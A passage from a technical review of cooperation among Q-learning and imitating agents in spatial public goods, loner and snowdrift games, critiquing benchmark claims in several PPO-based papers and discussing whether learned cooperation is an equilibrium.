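Learning also removed spiral waves in a model of three species that hunt one another in a rock-paper-scissors cycle. In *Decoding species coexistence*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) used Q-learning to set how readily individuals moved, with one shared Q-table per species. The species formed spirals when their movement rates were fixed, and often went extinct if they moved fast. Extinction became rare once movement was learned. Individuals learned to flee predators and stay near prey, and this mixture of fast and slow movement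 broke up the clusters.

But learning does not always prevent waves. In *Spatial Pattern Formation from Multi-Agent Learning in Public Goods Dilemmas*, Zhang and Zhao (2026) placed fixed cooperators and defectors on a ring and let them learn where to move. When cooperators learned four times as fast as defectors, they formed bands that travelled around the ring in all ten runs, at both pairs of learning rates tested. The bands depended on a learned preference for moving in the same direction. Players in the loner game cannot move, so neither study tests that game directly.

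### Separating the option from the rule

The thresholds suggest that the option matters far more than the rule here:

| Rule | Survival threshold when all must play | Survival threshold when players may leave |
|---|---|---|
| Fermi copying (Szabó and Hauert) | 4.526 | 2 |
| Q-learning (Zheng and colleagues) | 3.29 | 2.02 |

Zheng and colleagues compare the learners' threshold of 2.02 in the voluntary game with the copiers' threshold of 4.59 in the compulsory game, because they did not run copiers with the option to leave. This comparison makes the reduction look like an effect of learning, although copiers' threshold also falls when they can opt out. Below r = 2, full cooperation yields a lower payoff than opting out. Both rules sustain cooperation almost down to this limit, so their thresholds can differ very little.

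Self-regarding learners usually stop cooperating in the compulsory game, but Zheng and colleagues note in their 2026 review that adding loners led to stable cooperation among these learners at high r. The loners' income was adjustable in that study, so its results are not directly comparable with those for a fixed income of 1.

The two studies in the table also treat a lone participant differently. In Szabó and Hauert's game, a lone cooperator among loners earns the loner's income of 1. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) uses the same convention and notes that the first cooperator therefore has no advantage over loners, but two cooperators do. In the game of Zheng and colleagues, a lone cooperator contributes one unit and gets r back, so it can earn a profit of r − 1 without a partner.

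This difference could matter a good deal for learners. Suppose all four neighbours prefer to opt out but explore at ε = 0.01, so each defects by chance about once in 300 rounds. At r = 2.11, a player who cooperates among them earns 1.10 on average under the rule of Zheng and colleagues, but only 0.99 under that of Szabó and Hauert. Cooperating among such loners becomes better than opting out at r = 2.013 under the first rule, close to the observed threshold of 2.02, but only at r = 2.67 under the second. Learners might still cooperate below 2.67 under the second rule if enough cooperators survived the early rise in loners, but the observed threshold may partly reflect the higher payoff that the first rule gives a lone cooperator.

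The two rules seem to differ more at higher r. Among copiers, defectors gain most of what loners lose as r rises, and loners die out at r ≈ 4.6. Among learners, defectors never exceed about a fifth, and some loners remain even as r approaches 5. A learner can opt out when defectors are common around it and cooperate when they are rare, whereas a copying loner stays a loner until it copies someone else. This could explain why learners keep defection lower, but a firm comparison would need both groups to have the same rule for lone participants, switching cost and updating scheme.

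## The claim that Q-learning keeps cooperation stable, and the benchmark runs around it

Zhaoqilin Yang and colleagues at Guizhou University write in *PPO-ACT*, a paper about a rival method, that Q-learning in spatial public goods games "can maintain stable cooperative equilibrium even under free-riding incentives". This is the boldest claim in favour of Q-learning in the compulsory game, where nobody can opt out. They cite three earlier studies, none of which contains a Q-learner. In their own benchmark runs, many Q-learners keep contributing at values of r where free-riding gives the higher payoff. But many also withhold at r = 6, where it no longer does, so much of the cooperation at lower r may be noise.

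### The studies behind the claim

The first citation is Szolnoki and colleagues' study of how noise affects cooperation, in which all players copy their neighbours using the Fermi rule.

The second also uses the Fermi rule, at K = 0.5, but with a different game. In Szolnoki and Perc (2010), *Impact of critical mass on the evolution of cooperation*, groups produced nothing until the number of contributors reached a threshold. Every member then received r, regardless of how many more contributed. Cooperation was highest at an intermediate threshold, and with a threshold of one contributor, a few cooperators survived even at very low r.

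Because of the threshold, a player who withdraws from a group with exactly enough contributors saves 1 but loses r, and so does better by contributing whenever r is above 1. Some of the cooperation in this study therefore comes from players who would lose by free-riding in such a group.

The third study, *Coexistence of fraternity and egoism for spatial social dilemmas* by Szabó, Szolnoki and Czakó (2013), covers two-player games on a square lattice. Players are either egoists or "fraternal", meaning they care about their partners' income as well as their own. In each Glauber-type update, a player may switch to another action or personality, with a probability that depends on how much the switch would change the player's own utility.

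This rule is closer to Q-learning than imitation is, because players weigh their own options. But they keep no Q-table and ignore future rewards. In the public goods game, a selfish player using this rule would withhold their contribution at every r below 5, except by error. Szabó, Szolnoki and Czakó credit the fraternal players with shrinking the range of games that end in the tragedy of the commons.

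So the citations do not support the claim, although other studies support a weaker version of it. Zheng and colleagues and Li and colleagues both found that Q-learners can cooperate at values of r well below 5, in models where each player's payoff comes from a single group and learners can see something of what their neighbours do.

The group's later papers make similar claims. *TUC-PPO* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) says that Q-learning maintains cooperation despite strong free-riding incentives and performs consistently across different networks. For the second claim, it cites the same three studies and adds Szabó and Szolnoki (2011), *Selfishness, fraternity, and other-regarding preference in spatial evolutionary games*, another study of short-sighted players in two-player games on a square lattice. Only the first two of these four papers compare different networks, and they do so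 for players who copy others.

*TUC-PPO* cites three other sources for the first point. Watkins and Dayan's 1992 paper proves that Q-learning converges for a single learner in an unchanging environment, but that result does not carry over to a lattice where all the neighbours are learning too. Another source is about how energy users should bid in a market. Only the last, by Shi and Rong, is on a subject close to the claim, as it analyses algorithms like Q-learning through evolutionary game dynamics.

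*GRPO-GCC* and *MAPPO-LCR* repeat the claim, with citations from the same set of sources. *LMFPPO-UBP*, a 2026 paper by members of the group, instead states that methods such as Q-learning have trouble with convergence and stability. It cites Watkins and Dayan for this claim too.

### How the ranking changes with r

All five papers use Q-learning and Fermi copying as baselines for a method based on proximal policy optimisation (PPO) or a close relative. PPO trains a neural network that turns what a player observes into a probability of contributing. It raises the probability of actions that earned more than a second network had estimated, and limits how much the probabilities can change in one update to keep learning steady.

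The lattice has 200 × 200 players, and each player's payoff comes from all five of its groups. At the start, defectors fill the upper half and cooperators the lower half.

| r | Paper | Q-learners contributing | Fermi copiers contributing | More cooperation under |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | *GRPO-GCC* | about 30% | none | Q-learning |
| 3.3 | *TUC-PPO* | below 40% | none | Q-learning |
| 4.0 | *PPO-ACT* | about 42% | about 57% | Fermi |
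| 4.0 | *GRPO-GCC* | about 41% | just under 60% | Fermi |
| 4.3 | *LMFPPO-UBP* | about 45% | about 68% | Fermi |
| 4.4 | *MAPPO-LCR* | just under 50% | about 76% | Fermi |
| 6.0 | *PPO-ACT*, *GRPO-GCC*, *MAPPO-LCR* | below 60% | 100% | Fermi |

The ranking reverses somewhere between r = 3.7 and r = 4.0. Copiers go from no cooperation to full cooperation over a fairly narrow range, while cooperation among Q-learners rises slowly from about 30 per cent to somewhere below 60. Q-learning is ahead at r = 3.3 but more than 25 percentage points behind at r = 4.4, so a benchmark at a single value of r can favour either rule.

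The players using Fermi imitation behave roughly as earlier work predicts. Their cooperation starts near r = 3.7, close to the known threshold of 3.74 at K = 0.5. They reach full cooperation at about r = 5.1, below the usual 5.49. An unstated setting may differ from earlier work, or the last defectors may have died out by chance.

Whether the Q-learners' cooperation counts as stable depends on the paper and on what "stable" means. In *TUC-PPO*, the share of cooperators levels off after nearly 300 rounds, and in *MAPPO-LCR* it remains steady. In *PPO-ACT*, however, Yang and colleagues describe persistent oscillations around 42 per cent and no stable strategy formation, which is hard to reconcile with their own introduction. The Q-learners' cooperation mostly meets the two weaker definitions, survival and a settled share, and at r = 3.3 it lasts longer than cooperation among the Fermi imitators.

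### The shortfall at r = 6

The results at r = 6 weaken the case for Q-learning. With five-group payoffs, a player earns r − 5 more by contributing than by withholding, whatever the others do. At r = 6, contributing therefore earns a player 1 more in every round, yet fewer than 60 per cent of the Q-learners contribute.

Ordinary free-riding cannot explain this, because withholding a contribution no longer raises a player's immediate payoff. Withholding could still raise later payoffs if it led neighbours to contribute more, but Ku and colleagues found the opposite in their prisoner's dilemma, where learners cooperated more when their neighbours did.

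The papers' explanations also fail. Yang and colleagues blame the Q-table's failure to capture spatial correlations in *PPO-ACT*, and limited coordination between players in *GRPO-GCC*. But at r = 6 a player needs neither spatial information nor coordination to learn to contribute, because a table with one row and two entries is enough to learn that contributing earns more. Yang and colleagues' own plain PPO players, who receive the same payoffs without any bonus, all end up contributing once r is above 5. Q-tables can also support high cooperation, as they did for Li and colleagues' ten-state learners above r = 4.02 with one-group payoffs.

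The likelier causes are the baseline's settings. The papers list learning rates and discount factors for the PPO variants, but they don't give the state, learning rate, discount factor or exploration rate for Q-learning. They link to code repositories, but readers cannot reproduce the baseline from the text alone. Readers can still test some explanations against the published shares.

#### Constant exploration

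A high exploration rate would make some players withhold by chance. But under epsilon-greedy choice, it would also make some contribute by chance at low r, which limits how high the rate can be.

Exploration alone cannot explain why fewer than 60 per cent of the Q-learners in *GRPO-GCC* contribute at r = 6. Exploration makes at least a fraction ε/2 of the players contribute, and only about 30 per cent contribute at r = 3.0, so ε is at most about 0.6. If ε is the same in both runs and every player preferred contributing at r = 6, at least 70 per cent would contribute. Since fewer than 60 per cent do, at least a quarter of the players must prefer withholding. With ε = 0.01, that share rises to about 40 per cent.

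#### Noisy estimates and noisy choices

A high learning rate could keep players from learning that contributing earns more, because payoffs vary from round to round by much more than the gain from contributing. At r = 6, that gain is 1, while a player's payoff has a standard deviation of 3.6 if each of the twelve other players who affect it contributes independently half of the time.

As a rough estimate, if players ignore future rewards and keep both estimates up to date, a player with α = 0.1 would correctly rank contributing first about 80 per cent of the time. With α = 0.9, when the estimate is little more than the latest payoff, this would fall to about 59 per cent, close to the published ceiling.

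A noisy choice rule would have a similar effect. Some Q-learners use softmax choice instead of epsilon-greedy, which means that the odds of taking an action rise smoothly with its estimated value. Take the simplest version, in which the odds depend only on the immediate gain of r − 5, and set the noise so that 30 per cent contribute at r = 3. The rule then gives the following shares:

| r | Share from the noisy choice rule | Published share of Q-learners |
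|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 30% (set to match) | about 30% |
| 4.0 | 40% | 41–42% |
| 4.3 | 43% | about 45% |
| 4.4 | 44% | just under 50% |
| 5.0 | 50% | 55% |
| 6.0 | 60% | below 60% |

This shows that players with no memory, no foresight and no view of their neighbours could produce nearly the whole curve if they choose somewhat at random and slightly favour the action with the higher payoff, though it doesn't show that the baseline uses softmax.

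An experiment in *MAPPO-LCR* supports the same conclusion. Yang and colleagues varied the reward their neural-network players received for keeping their choices random. More randomness made cooperation appear at lower r but slowed the approach to full cooperation above r = 5. The Q-learning baseline also has too much cooperation at low r and too little at high r.

#### Too little exploration in too short a run

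Players who explore rarely might also stay with whatever they happened to do first. For example, suppose a learner has a single row in its table, with both entries starting at zero, α = 0.1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01. At r = 6, with half of the others contributing, it earns 12 per round by withholding, and its estimate for withholding climbs towards 120. Contributing once would be worth 121, but the learner needs about 46 exploratory contributions to raise that estimate from zero to above 120. At one such contribution every 200 rounds, that takes about 9,200 rounds, nearly the full length of a 10,000-round run.

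Random payoffs would make some of these switches happen earlier, while a table with more rows would delay them. Either way, slow switching should appear as a drift over thousands of rounds. The *TUC-PPO* run at r = 3.3 levels off after about 300 rounds, and the *PPO-ACT* run at r = 4.0 fluctuates around a constant level throughout, which counts against slow learning as the explanation at those values of r. The papers show no time course for r = 6, so slow learning or an error in the baseline could still explain that result.

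#### What this means at low r

The same doubt applies at r = 3.3, where Q-learning looks best and a contributor gives up 1.7 per round. Players who fail to act on a gain of 1 at r = 6 may also fail to act on this loss, in which case their contributions would be weak evidence about whether learning sustains cooperation.

The three-state learners of Zheng and colleagues have a threshold of 3.29 with one-group payoffs. At r = 3.0 they contribute hardly more than exploration alone would produce, about 0.5 per cent. In the *GRPO-GCC* benchmark, the figure at the same r is 30 per cent, even though five-group payoffs probably make it harder for learners to reward one another. A difference this large is more likely to come from noise or unfinished learning than from reciprocity.

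Anyone rerunning the benchmark could check this by starting at r = 6. With epsilon-greedy choice and enough rounds, a working Q-learner should contribute in all but about ε/2 of rounds. Its behaviour at r = 3.3 is worth interpreting only if it passes this test.

### Starting layout and training length

The split start gives the copiers a cluster of 20,000 cooperators, so the population skips the early phase in which isolated cooperators die out. This matters most near the threshold or on a small lattice.

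At r = 3.3, the copiers in *TUC-PPO* lost all cooperation before round 300 even though they started with the block, so the loss is hard to blame on the starting layout. The layout probably made little difference to the final level at r = 4.0 either, because the low-noise copiers of Flores and colleagues settled at the same share of cooperation whether they started from a single successful cluster or a scattered layout.

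The starting layout of cooperators and defectors should matter less for Q-learners, which store what they have learned in Q-tables. Two populations with the same layout can behave differently from the second round on if one starts with Q-tables full of zeros and the other with random values. The papers describe the layout in detail but not the starting Q-tables.

Starting with all defectors would separate the two rules more clearly, because Q-learners can escape universal defection by exploring, while imitators without mutation cannot. Yang's group ran this test only with its own methods. From universal defection, *PPO-ACT* players reached full cooperation at r = 4.8 and *TUC-PPO* players at r = 3.5. Without the same test for Q-learning, it is unclear whether the population would reach its 42 per cent cooperation at r = 4.0 from any starting state.

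The length of the runs is another weak point. In *TUC-PPO*, the baselines ran for 10,000 rounds and the PPO variants for only 1,000, but all PPO players share one network that learns from 40,000 experiences per round, while a Q-learner with its own table learns from one. Among the Q-learners of Li and colleagues, cooperation at low r collapsed only after about 10,000 steps, which is when the baseline runs in *TUC-PPO* end.

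In Zhang and Zhao's study of learned movement, longer training changed the results. Travelling bands appeared among the moving Q-learners after 200 training episodes, or roughly 80,000 decisions per player. With further training, the bands disappeared at some learning rates and emerged at others where they had been absent.

Longer training reversed the ranking of two conditions. After 200 episodes, total welfare was higher when both types learned at the same rate than when only cooperators learned (1,977 against 1,759), but between episodes 1,400 and 1,600 it was lower (1,587 against 1,731). These players never choose whether to contribute, so the numbers don't transfer to the benchmark. But a ranking of Q-learners at a single stopping time can be misleading, and 80,000 decisions is already eight times the length of the benchmark runs.

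### The extra help for the winning methods

In each paper the new method comes out ahead of both baselines. It also gets help that the baselines do not.

*PPO-ACT* players receive no bonus, but they train for 1,000 rounds at r = 5.0 before the test begins. At that value contributing doesn't lower a player's payoff, so the network can learn to contribute before doing so lowers payoffs. In the run at r = 4.0, all players then contributed and kept contributing. In the run at r = 3.0, they all contributed for a few rounds, but cooperation was gone by round 27.

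The other methods change the rewards:

- *TUC-PPO* mixes the ordinary payoff with a team reward, which is a contributor's payoff from its own group and zero for anyone who withholds. It also penalises the network when the average team reward is too low.
- *GRPO-GCC* multiplies contributors' payoffs by a bonus that is largest, at 25 per cent, when half of the population contributes.
- *MAPPO-LCR* adds 0.75 for each contributor in the player's own group, including the player itself.
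- *LMFPPO-UBP* fines a player who withholds 0.5 for each neighbour who contributes.

These additions lower the r at which contributing becomes worthwhile. The table gives the new break-even point when half of the other players contribute. The value for *TUC-PPO* uses equal weights on the ordinary payoff and the team reward, and leaves out the penalty.

| Method | Contributing pays above r = | Cooperation reported from r = |
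|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5 | about 5 |
| *MAPPO-LCR* | 4.25 | 4.4 |
| *LMFPPO-UBP* | 4 | 4.3 |
| *TUC-PPO* | 3.75 | 3.4 in most runs, 3.7 in all |
| *GRPO-GCC* | 3.57 | 3.6 |

The thresholds follow the bonuses closely. Most of these methods' advantage at low r therefore seems to come from the changed rewards, and a copier or Q-learner given the same bonus might also cooperate at a lower r. The baselines evidently played the ordinary game, since the copiers start cooperating near r = 3.7 or slightly below across the papers.

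Without a bonus or a head start, the neural-network methods lose their advantage at low r. At r = 3.3, plain PPO and copying both ended in universal defection, while some Q-learners kept contributing. At r = 4.4, plain MAPPO, a version of PPO whose second network takes the whole lattice as input during training, also ended in universal defection. In the same comparison, just under half of the Q-learners and about 76 per cent of the copiers contributed.

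The papers report repeated trials only for the PPO variants and related methods, with 50 runs at each r. The Q-learning and Fermi figures have no error bars. For a settled mixture on 40,000 sites, the share should vary little between runs, and the figures of 41 and 42 per cent at r = 4.0 agree well. But if both papers used the same code, the agreement shows only that the code gives consistent results.

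The winning methods look less reliable in the repeated trials than in the displayed runs. Almost every run of *PPO-ACT* and *TUC-PPO* ended with either everyone or nobody contributing, so the midpoint of each confidence interval gives the number of successful runs. *PPO-ACT* succeeded in 31 of 50 runs at r = 3.0, although the displayed run at that value ended in universal defection. It succeeded in only 20 at r = 3.2 and in 39 at r = 4.0. A higher return on contributions should not make cooperation less likely, so luck during training may matter a good deal. *GRPO-GCC* reports cooperation above 80 per cent from r = 3.6 in its text, but the interval from its repeated trials at that value is only 5 to 22 per cent.

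The comparison at r = 3.3 is weakened most. In the run that *TUC-PPO* displays, all players contribute within 20 rounds, far above the Q-learners' level of just under 40 per cent. The interval from the 50 trials is 3 to 21 per cent, which corresponds to about 6 successful runs. In the other 44, cooperation ended at or near zero, well below the Q-learning baseline.

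## Whether learned cooperation is an equilibrium

A population of Q-learners can contribute at a steady rate even though each player would earn more by withholding. Such a population is not stable in the strictest sense, which requires that no player could gain by changing its behaviour while everyone else's learned behaviour stays fixed. Herings, Michaelides and Seel (2026) applied tests of this kind to Q-learners in *Algorithmic Learning in Local and Global Public Goods Games*, and almost none of their runs passed the strictest test. Other recent work proves that cooperation among Q-learners can be an equilibrium, but only under conditions that many lattice models do not meet.

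### One pattern, two sets of incentives

If the chessboard pattern of contributors and withholders flips every round, each player alternates between contributing and withholding, while the share of contributors stays at one half. At r = 2.67, with one-group payoffs, a player earns 2.14 in the rounds when it withholds and −0.47 in the rounds when it contributes, or 0.84 on average.

It is not an equilibrium for all players to alternate regardless of what their neighbours do. A player who stops contributing alternately earns 2.14 and 0, an average of 1.07.

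If the neighbours would instead stop contributing for good after a missed contribution, the player does better to keep contributing whenever it is due to. With γ = 0.9, continuing from a round in which it is due to contribute yields about 7.7 in discounted rewards, while stopping yields nothing because the neighbours are withholding in that round and would never contribute again.

Players take the same actions on the lattice whether or not their learned cooperation is an equilibrium. Their Q-tables differ only in the action they assign after a missed contribution, which never happens. A plot of the share of contributors therefore cannot distinguish the two cases.

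Actual Q-learners also switch between exploiting their partner and being exploited. Meylahn and Schäfer (2026), in *Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners*, simulated pairs of learners in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. In the rounds where only one player cooperated, each player was the exploiter about half the time.

### Three tests of a learned strategy

Herings, Michaelides and Seel consider strategies that stay the same from round to round and depend only on what the player itself observes. They define three tests, from weakest to strictest:

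- **One-shot deviation optimality:** a player cannot gain by acting differently once and then returning to its strategy.
- **Nash equilibrium:** a player cannot gain by switching to any other strategy.
- **Subgame-perfect Nash equilibrium:** a player cannot gain by switching strategy from any situation that could arise, including those that normal play never reaches.

A two-player example shows how a strategy can pass the one-shot test and still fail the Nash test. Suppose cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 1.8, and γ is 0.9. One player always cooperates. Its partner uses win-stay, lose-shift, which in this game means it cooperates if both players did the same thing in the last round and defects otherwise.

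If both players keep cooperating, the first player's discounted rewards total 8. If it defects once and cooperates from then on, their actions never match again, so its partner defects forever and the total drops to −7.2. But if it defects in every round, its partner cooperates every other round and the total rises to 9.5, so a test that checks only single-round deviations would miss this profitable one.

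Tit-for-tat, which copies the partner's last action, passes the Nash test but fails the subgame-perfect test. If both players use it and start by cooperating, each earns a total of 8, and neither can do better because the other would retaliate against a defection. But if one player defects by mistake, retaliating sets off alternating defections and earns the other player only 4.7, while forgiving the mistake would earn 8.

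### What the learners acquired

Herings, Michaelides and Seel studied a global game, in which a player's reward depends on the contributions of all other players, and a local game, in which it depends only on those of its neighbours. The local game comes from a 1998 model by Eshel, Samuelson and Shaked. They derived every subgame-perfect equilibrium in which all players use the same strategy for both games. These equilibria depend on the cost of contributing, the discount factor and the probability that a player takes an action by mistake (a tremble).

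They then simulated Q-learners under different parameter settings and measured how close each outcome came to passing each test. The distance matters because learned values are never exact. Two players may both fail a test, but one who could gain only a trivial amount by deviating is closer to passing than one who could gain a lot.

Almost no runs reached a subgame-perfect equilibrium. In the global game, a moderate share reached a Nash equilibrium. Many outcomes, especially in the local game, failed even the one-shot test, meaning some player could have gained by acting differently once.

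The learners typically learned to cooperate conditionally, basing their contributions on what others had done and punishing free-riding moderately by withholding some of their own contributions.

Mild punishment can be enough to deter free-riding. In a group of five contributors at r = 4, with one-group payoffs, a player gains 0.2 by withholding once. If one other member responds by withholding for one round, the player loses 0.8, or 0.72 after discounting at γ = 0.9. The discounted loss exceeds the gain whenever r is above 2.63, the threshold calculated earlier for two contributors who support each other.

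Players have more difficulty learning punishments that are worth carrying out, probably because they get so little practice. Suppose that all five members normally contribute and explore at ε = 0.01. For any one player, exactly two of the other four withhold by chance about once in 6,700 rounds. The player tries its less-preferred response in only one in 200 of those cases, or about once in 1.3 million rounds. Its Q-table can therefore rank the two responses wrongly for a very long time, which fails the subgame-perfect test even if the situation hardly ever occurs.

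Herings and colleagues found that players coordinated on conditional cooperation more easily in the global game than in the local one. As a result, Q-learning led to more cooperation in the global game, unlike imitation. These comparisons are between games under the same learning rule, so they do not show that Q-learners cooperate more than imitators in either game.

Imitators do badly in a global game because contributors cannot form protective clusters. For Q-learners, local interaction may hinder cooperation, because a player who withholds to punish one neighbour also hurts the others, who may then withhold in turn. Most of the lattice models have this problem. Li and colleagues' hypergraph model reduces it by letting players withhold from one group and keep contributing to the rest.

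### Why the learners may never settle

Watkins and Dayan's convergence proof for a single Q-learner requires that each action in a given state always has the same average reward and the same probability of leading to each next state. It also requires the learning rate to shrink over time in a suitable way, so that random variation in rewards eventually stops moving the estimates.

The first condition fails when other players are also learning. Suppose a player's neighbours often contribute, and the player learns that withholding earns a high reward. It withholds more, which lowers the neighbours' rewards and may lead them to withhold too. If they do, the player's estimates are out of date. As it corrects them, its behaviour changes again, which changes the rewards its neighbours learn from. This process can settle down, but we can't infer that it will from the single-learner proof.

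Zhang and Zhao add that a player's local observations may leave out information that affects what happens next, so the same observed state can lead to different results depending on how the player reached it. They therefore treat Q-learning as a model of how players adapt and do not assume that it converges or finds the best policy.

In one study, researchers stopped all learning after training and observed how the players moved with their Q-tables fixed. A similar method could test for equilibrium on a lattice, by freezing every player's table except one and letting the remaining player learn against the others. If that player found a strategy that earned more than its old one, the population would not be in equilibrium. If it found none, the result would be less certain, because the player might have missed a better strategy.

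Constant exploration and learning rates also keep players from settling permanently on a combination of strategies. Meylahn and Schäfer therefore measured the share of time a pair of learners spent in cooperative combinations. Each learner remembers both players' last actions and so has 16 possible strategies, which gives the pair 256 combinations.

Even with two players, the starting values could affect this share for a very long time. Meylahn and Schäfer ran each simulation for 200 million rounds and limited their main analysis to learning and exploration rates of at least 0.1 and discount factors of at most 0.85. In that range, the starting values usually stopped mattering before the simulation ended. Lattice studies often use a higher discount factor (γ = 0.9) and a lower exploration rate (ε = 0.01), both of which slow convergence. The average over thousands of players on a lattice may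 still settle much sooner than the behaviour of any one pair.

An average that looks settled can also be temporary. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in the All-or-Nothing Public Goods game on Networks* (Meylahn, 2025) simulated a different kind of learner, whose behaviour eventually becomes uniform across the network. On complex networks, mixtures of contributors and non-contributors seemed to stabilise before that happened.

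### When cooperation is an equilibrium for Q-learners

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derived a condition under which a set of learned strategies is stable. In every situation a player can distinguish, the action its strategy prescribes must have a strictly higher long-run value than any other action, given how the other players act. If this holds and the learning rate is small, learning on average restores the Q-values after a small disturbance. The result does not guarantee that learners starting from other Q-values will reach these strategies.

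In the ordinary public goods game without memory, only defection meets the equilibrium condition. Much the same is true of self-regarding learners, because their neighbours cannot respond to what they do. Steady cooperation among either kind of learner is therefore not an equilibrium in groups of five when r is below 5. This result does not cover learners who remember what others did, such as the ten-state learners on the hypergraph.

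Memory makes cooperative equilibria possible. In a repeated two-player game where cooperating costs c and gives the partner b, Geng and colleagues found two:

| Strategy | Condition for stability with rare exploration | Minimum γ for b = 5, c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then always defect | γ > c / b | 0.20 |
| Win-stay, lose-shift | γ > c / (b − c) | 0.25 |

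Grim trigger needs slightly less patience, but one exploratory defection can end cooperation for a long time. Win-stay, lose-shift recovers after two rounds, and the simulated learners reached it even when they started out defecting. Tit-for-tat is not an equilibrium for these learners because a player facing it would do better to forgive.

*Self-Play Q-Learners Can Provably Collude in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Bertrand, Duque et al., 2023) proves that learners can move from constant defection to win-stay, lose-shift if their initial Q-values are optimistic enough and their learning and exploration rates are small enough. Both players in the proof share one Q-table, so they always learn the same thing at the same time. The proof therefore does not apply to a lattice, where each player has its own table and its own neighbours.

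Learners may also not spend most of their time at a cooperative equilibrium, even when one exists. Meylahn and Schäfer compared how easily random changes in the Q-values would dislodge players from win-stay, lose-shift and from constant defection. For each strategy, they found the smallest gap in any state between the Q-values of the preferred action and the alternative. They predicted that cooperation dominates when this gap is larger for win-stay, lose-shift than for constant defection.

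When mutual cooperation pays 0.8, mutual defection 0.1, exploiting a cooperator 1 and being exploited 0, win-stay, lose-shift becomes an equilibrium at γ = 0.29 if there is very little exploration. Meylahn and Schäfer's formula predicts that it dominates only above γ = 0.43. This predicted threshold rises to 0.54 at ε = 0.1 and 0.71 at ε = 0.2. In their simulations, the formula was very good at predicting whether players spent most of their time in mutual defection. It was much less accurate for mutual cooperation, partly because players often spent many rounds in which only one of them cooperated.

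#### When free-riding damages the pool

Geng and colleagues also found a cooperative equilibrium in public goods games where players do not observe one another. The game has a good state with synergy factor r_A and a bad state with a lower factor r_B. Each round, the good state turns bad with a probability equal to the share of members who withhold. The group returns to the good state only if everyone contributes. Contributing in both states is then stable if the group size is below

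r_A + γ × (r_A − r_B),

provided that γ × (r_A − r_B) is at least 1. With r_A = 2.8, r_B = 1.2 and γ = 0.999, the limit is 4.4, so the equilibrium exists for groups of three and four. In a single round, each member of such a group would still earn more by withholding. For groups of five with the same r_B and γ, r_A would have to be above 3.10.

In simulations that started from defection, groups of three learned to contribute, and cooperation became less common as groups grew. Here players contribute to keep the pool productive and do not depend on their neighbours to reward them. Full defection is also stable, so even in small groups the outcome depends on whether learners leave it.

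### Steady cooperation without an incentive

Mintz and Fu (2024), in *Evolutionary Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Group Social Dilemmas*, simulated groups of five Q-learners without memory. In one game, each contribution returned 0.9 to every member, which corresponds to r = 4.5. Contributing therefore always lowered a player's own payoff by 0.1. With a high learning rate and a low discount factor, the players still contributed 85 per cent of the time after 500 rounds, averaged over 100 runs.

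Random choice alone cannot explain the 85 per cent contribution rate. The players used a softmax rule with a temperature of 0.5, which sets how random their choices are. Contributing earns 0.1 less than withholding, so players who valued the two actions correctly would have contributed about 45 per cent of the time. To contribute 85 per cent of the time, a player has to value contributing about 0.87 more than withholding.

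A likely reason is that players change their behaviour together. Those who start contributing together all earn more, and those who start withholding together all earn less, so each learns to favour contributing. The others' actions affect a player's reward much more than its own choice does, so the 0.1 it would save by withholding is hard to detect. Mintz and Fu found similar levels of cooperation when each contribution returned 1.1 and contributing really was the better choice.

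Geng and colleagues describe a related effect mathematically for two learners without memory who start with the same Q-values. At b = 2 and c = 1, each learner would gain 1 by defecting in any round. If their initial values are optimistic enough and ε is below 0.29, they can still settle into a pattern where they estimate both actions to be equally valuable and mostly cooperate. At ε = 0.01, the formula gives a cooperation rate of about 99 per cent. Geng and colleagues call this a pseudo-equilibrium and attribute it to too little exploration and biased estimates. When ε is above 0.29, the pseudo-equilibrium disappears and only mutual defection remains.

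Checking whether a player could gain by deviating tests for such false stability more directly than raising the exploration rate, which also disrupts genuine reciprocity. The claim of a stable equilibrium in *PPO-ACT* would require this check. In that paper's benchmark at r = 4, a player gains 1 per round by withholding from all five of its groups. Cooperation could be an equilibrium only if the neighbours' responses reduce the player's payoff by more than it gains. Without knowing the learners' state, readers cannot tell whether the neighbours can respond at all.

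## Agents that both learn and copy

Copiers cannot bring back an action that nobody plays any more, while Q-learners are slow and seldom build clusters. A population that uses both rules might avoid both weaknesses. In their 2026 review, Zheng and colleagues write that studies of mixed rules often find a best ratio, at which players cooperate more than under either rule alone. Testing this requires running the mixture, learners alone and copiers alone with the same payoffs. Many hybrid models also add something else that can raise cooperation by itself. For example, one public goods study listed in the review combines Q-learning and the Fermi rule with punishment.

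*PPO-ACT* cites another paper that combines Q-learning with the Fermi rule, *Learning and propagation* (2024) by Shen and colleagues, but benchmarks the two rules only separately.

### Players who switch between the rules

In *A memory-based spatial evolutionary game* (Pi, Feng and Deng, 2024), players switch between learning and copying. They copy by the Fermi rule and learn with a Q-table whose state is the number of cooperating neighbours. In each round, a copier becomes a learner with probability q and a learner becomes a copier with probability p, so in the long run a share q / (p + q) of the players are learning. When p = q = 0.5, each player in effect chooses between the two rules at random every round, with equal probability.

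The agents play the snowdrift game, a two-player game in which the best choice is the opposite of the partner's. In the main comparison, two cooperators earn 1 each and two defectors earn 0. When the choices differ, the cooperator earns 0.4 and the defector 1.6. Payoffs from the last five rounds count, with less weight on older ones.

Pi and colleagues found that cooperation rose as copiers turned into learners more often. They varied p and q from 0 to 1, which covers populations of only copiers and only learners under the same payoffs. Because they describe a rise rather than a peak at an intermediate mixture, the gain seems to come from the learners and not from mixing the two.

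The game's payoffs help explain why learners do well. A player with k cooperating neighbours out of four earns 1.6 + 0.6k by cooperating and 1.6k by defecting, so cooperating earns more immediately when at most one neighbour cooperates. A learner who can count cooperating neighbours can discover this without foresight. Consistent with this, Pi and colleagues found more cooperation with a high learning rate and a low discount factor, while Zheng and colleagues found the reverse in the public goods game. In that game, contributing always lowers the immediate payoff when r is below 5, so the benefit of adding learners may not carry over.

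Learners do not always help, even in the snowdrift game. When a cooperator facing a defector earned 0.7 and the defector earned 1.3, a population of only copiers reached full cooperation if they remembered ten rounds and counted each round 90 per cent as much as the one after it. In an even mixture of learners and copiers, longer memory lowered cooperation. The mixture could not have reached full cooperation anyway, because its learners explored at ε = 0.1, which makes about 2.5 per cent of all players defect at random.

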